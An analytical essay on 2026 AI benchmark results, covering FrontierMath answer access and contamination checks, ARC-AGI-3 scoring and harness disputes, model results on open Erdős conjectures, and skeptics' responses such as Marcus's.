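ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* credits reasoning models with some fluid intelligence and treats their progress on ARC-AGI-2 as an early sign of the abilities that made AI coding tools useful. It also says that models "remain bound to task-specific training", though they now practise chains of reasoning instead of memorising answers. Both can be true, since a model that practises reasoning on puzzles may learn habits that help it elsewhere. Finding out how far those habits help requires testing the model on tasks it hasn't practised.

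### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath raised a more direct worry because OpenAI had paid for the test and had many of the answers. Epoch AI didn't mention this when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's score of more than 25%. In January 2025, a contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had prevented disclosure until around o3's launch and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

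Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a verbal promise about its training data, but they can compare a model's scores on problems whose answers the company has with its scores on held-out problems. If a model has memorised answers, it should do better on the first group. Epoch AI made this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026:

| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
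|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

On Tier 4, the model solved 11 of the 20 held-out problems but only 7 of the 28 that OpenAI had. Epoch AI says that neither difference in the table is statistically significant. For Tier 4, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about a 7% chance of a split at least this uneven if access made no difference. The held-out problems may also have been easier. Epoch AI reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, when five of the eight problems it solved were held out. Scores for other companies' models on the same two groups would help show whether difficulty explains the gap.

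The gap on Tiers 1 to 3 is in the direction that leaked answers would produce, but it is about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. Even if the model's true success rate was 42%, leaked answers would have added only about eight points to its overall 50%. The check is weaker here, though, because OpenAI has the text of all 290 problems and lacks only the solutions to 53. It could in principle have worked out those solutions itself.

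Anthropic's result is a better check, because Epoch AI describes OpenAI's access to the problems as exclusive. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the corrected Tier 4, and OpenAI's access can't explain Anthropic's score.

Held-out problems protect only against leaks. Any company can still pay mathematicians to write other difficult problems with exact answers and train its models on those. But FrontierMath covers many branches of mathematics, and a model that learns to solve new problems in all of them through such practice has learned a lot of mathematics. Training aimed at the test is therefore less of a concern here than for coloured grids, where practice may teach little that is useful outside the test.

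### A test that models hadn't practised

ARC-AGI-3 opened in March 2026. Each task is a small computer game on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experimenting what the controls do and how to win. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new rules. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

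ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games as demonstrations and kept the other 110 private. It made the private games harder and gave them different rules so that practice on the public ones would help less. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize included it only if at least two of them finished every level.

The scoring rewards players for learning quickly. If *h* is the number of actions a typical successful person needed to finish a level, and *a* is the number the model needed, the model's score for that level is

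(*h*/*a*)²

up to a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 therefore gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Even a model that finished every level just within that limit would score only 4%, so very low scores can hide some success. Big jumps can also overstate progress, since halving the number of actions multiplies a level's score by four.

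The best model at ARC-AGI-3's launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A month earlier, Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The contrast suggests that success on the older puzzles depended at least partly on their format. But ARC-AGI-3 also requires models to explore and choose goals, and its scoring is much harsher, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much skill failed to carry over.

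For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize used AI tools to review 160 game replays and reasoning traces, then checked the findings by hand. The models often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. They also kept treating new games as versions of old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. It then got stuck on the second level, where the player had to match shapes and push things. A model that relies heavily on what it has seen before would likely make such mistakes, but ARC Prize doesn't say how common each was.

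Scores stayed near zero for only a few months:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With the provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| By May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so by July it could have trained the model on similar games. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's gain on the test.

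Guanghan Ning runs a private test of interactive puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and its Witness score of 43.4 was statistically level with those of Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. It wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games.

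Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated failure, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite a much lower total score. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Opus 5 probably did get better at unfamiliar games, but by less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the "Provider Adapter" harness because the two differ in what they let the model remember. In the standard harness, a model sees its earlier notes but loses the reasoning behind them after each action. The adapter keeps that reasoning, which stays hidden from the tester, and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context limit. Even at the "none" reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, compared with 35.2% in the standard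 harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The full run also cost less with the adapter, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from that dispute. It is about five times the official 7.8%, so the tripling in the title may refer to a different set of games.

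Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers a harness made for the benchmark off limits, but thinks general settings available to every customer are fair if the tester reports them and their cost. ARC Prize had good reason to exclude custom harnesses. A Duke University harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

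Sources disagree about which kind of harness the adapter is. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it proprietary and says rival developers can't use it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says it relies on documented features any developer can call. Both may be right, because a customer can turn on these features for OpenAI's models but not for a rival's. The adapter is fair by Chollet's standard.

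The 62.7% is the score to compare with other models. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% under the same conditions, so Astra was far better at learning a game with only its own notes. The 99.9% better shows whether Astra can learn these games at all, since the people in ARC Prize's study could also remember their recent thoughts. According to TNW, many reports, including its own, wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's 38.3% is a closer comparison for the 99.9%, if OpenAI ran a similar test.

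Either score could reflect training on similar games. ARC Prize says it wants its official leaderboard to discount models trained on artificial look-alikes, but when developers keep their training data secret, that is much harder to enforce than a ban on custom harnesses.

Results on other tests suggest that Astra's gains were uneven. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of many benchmarks, the same as the model it replaced. It made up answers less often and did better on long office tasks, but it got worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The unchanged score doesn't show a general leap as large as the one on ARC-AGI-3, though an average can hide real progress.

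### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematics problems have no known answers that could leak. In March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 38% on Tier 4, Epoch AI also tested it on *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a separate collection of unsolved problems. It solved none. It made some new observations on one problem, but the problem's author had anticipated observations of that kind and thought them fairly uninteresting.

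Models also looked weak at writing formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. In January, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) described this in *Thinking Machines* as "far more brittle" than writing code.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) collects 68 conjectures from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on Erdős's problems, chose problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality. By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 (25%).

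In this test, a model gets one attempt at each conjecture to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, the proof-checking language, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of work. It has no internet access, but it can search 476,000 stored mathematics papers dated up to 2022. No model that Epoch AI had evaluated by 29 October had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, when all the problems were still unsolved, so none of them could have learned a solution in training.

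The 17 solutions include every one Epoch AI lists, even those found by people or in attempts that didn't follow its rules, so the total isn't any one model's score. Many were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released together in October. To judge how reliably OpenAI's system solves such problems, one would need to know how many others it failed on and how much computing it used.

Even so, these solutions are the best evidence that the gains in mathematics went beyond practice for a test. Developers surely train models to write proofs, but a correct proof of an open conjecture is new mathematics however the model learned to find it. Yang-Hui He, a mathematician who helped write Tier 4, argues that 2026 may be the most significant year in mathematics since Euclid, though he is an enthusiast and made that judgement within weeks of the results.

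Success in mathematics, however, is weak evidence of ability in other kinds of work. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the longstanding cycle double cover conjecture, yet in the standard harness the same model scored 7.8% on games that untrained people can finish. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July commentary, Alberto called that score both "scandalously bad and scandalously good", since GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% about three months earlier.

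### What skeptics conceded and what they still held

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written on the day of the model's release, Marcus called Astra "pretty impressive" and accepted that several reports suggested "a genuine advance". He was warmer about it than about GPT-5, though he labelled his verdict very tentative.

Marcus also claimed some vindication. For nearly a decade he had argued that AI needs symbolic world models, meaning explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can reason with. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. One entry gave the player's coordinates and recorded that it was "empty, facing west", and others listed the exact order in which to lengthen or shorten parts of a mechanism. These notes look like what Marcus had asked for, but they don't show whether OpenAI built in a separate symbolic component or a language model learned to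 write this way through ordinary training. Marcus complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how the system worked.

He thought the key unanswered question was how robust the ability is. He expected Astra to do best where a program can check the answer and to have "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks. He also noted that enthusiasts, but not skeptics, had received early access. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus and two colleagues argue that people who say AGI is already here mistake high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, for real-world flexibility.

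ARC Prize gave up the prediction it had made before ARC-AGI-3 came out, that models would need many more actions than people even when they eventually solved a game. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

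ARC Prize had earlier claimed that reasoning models need knowledge of a field and checkable feedback. Astra's success weakens this claim, since nobody gave it the rules of the private games, but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI may have trained the model on many other games with checkable results.

Marcus has named some harder tests. At the end of 2024, he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI would manage ten specific tasks. As far as Marcus knew in September 2026, no AI had done any of them. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the ten describe something closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Failing those would be weak evidence against general ability, since most people would fail them too.
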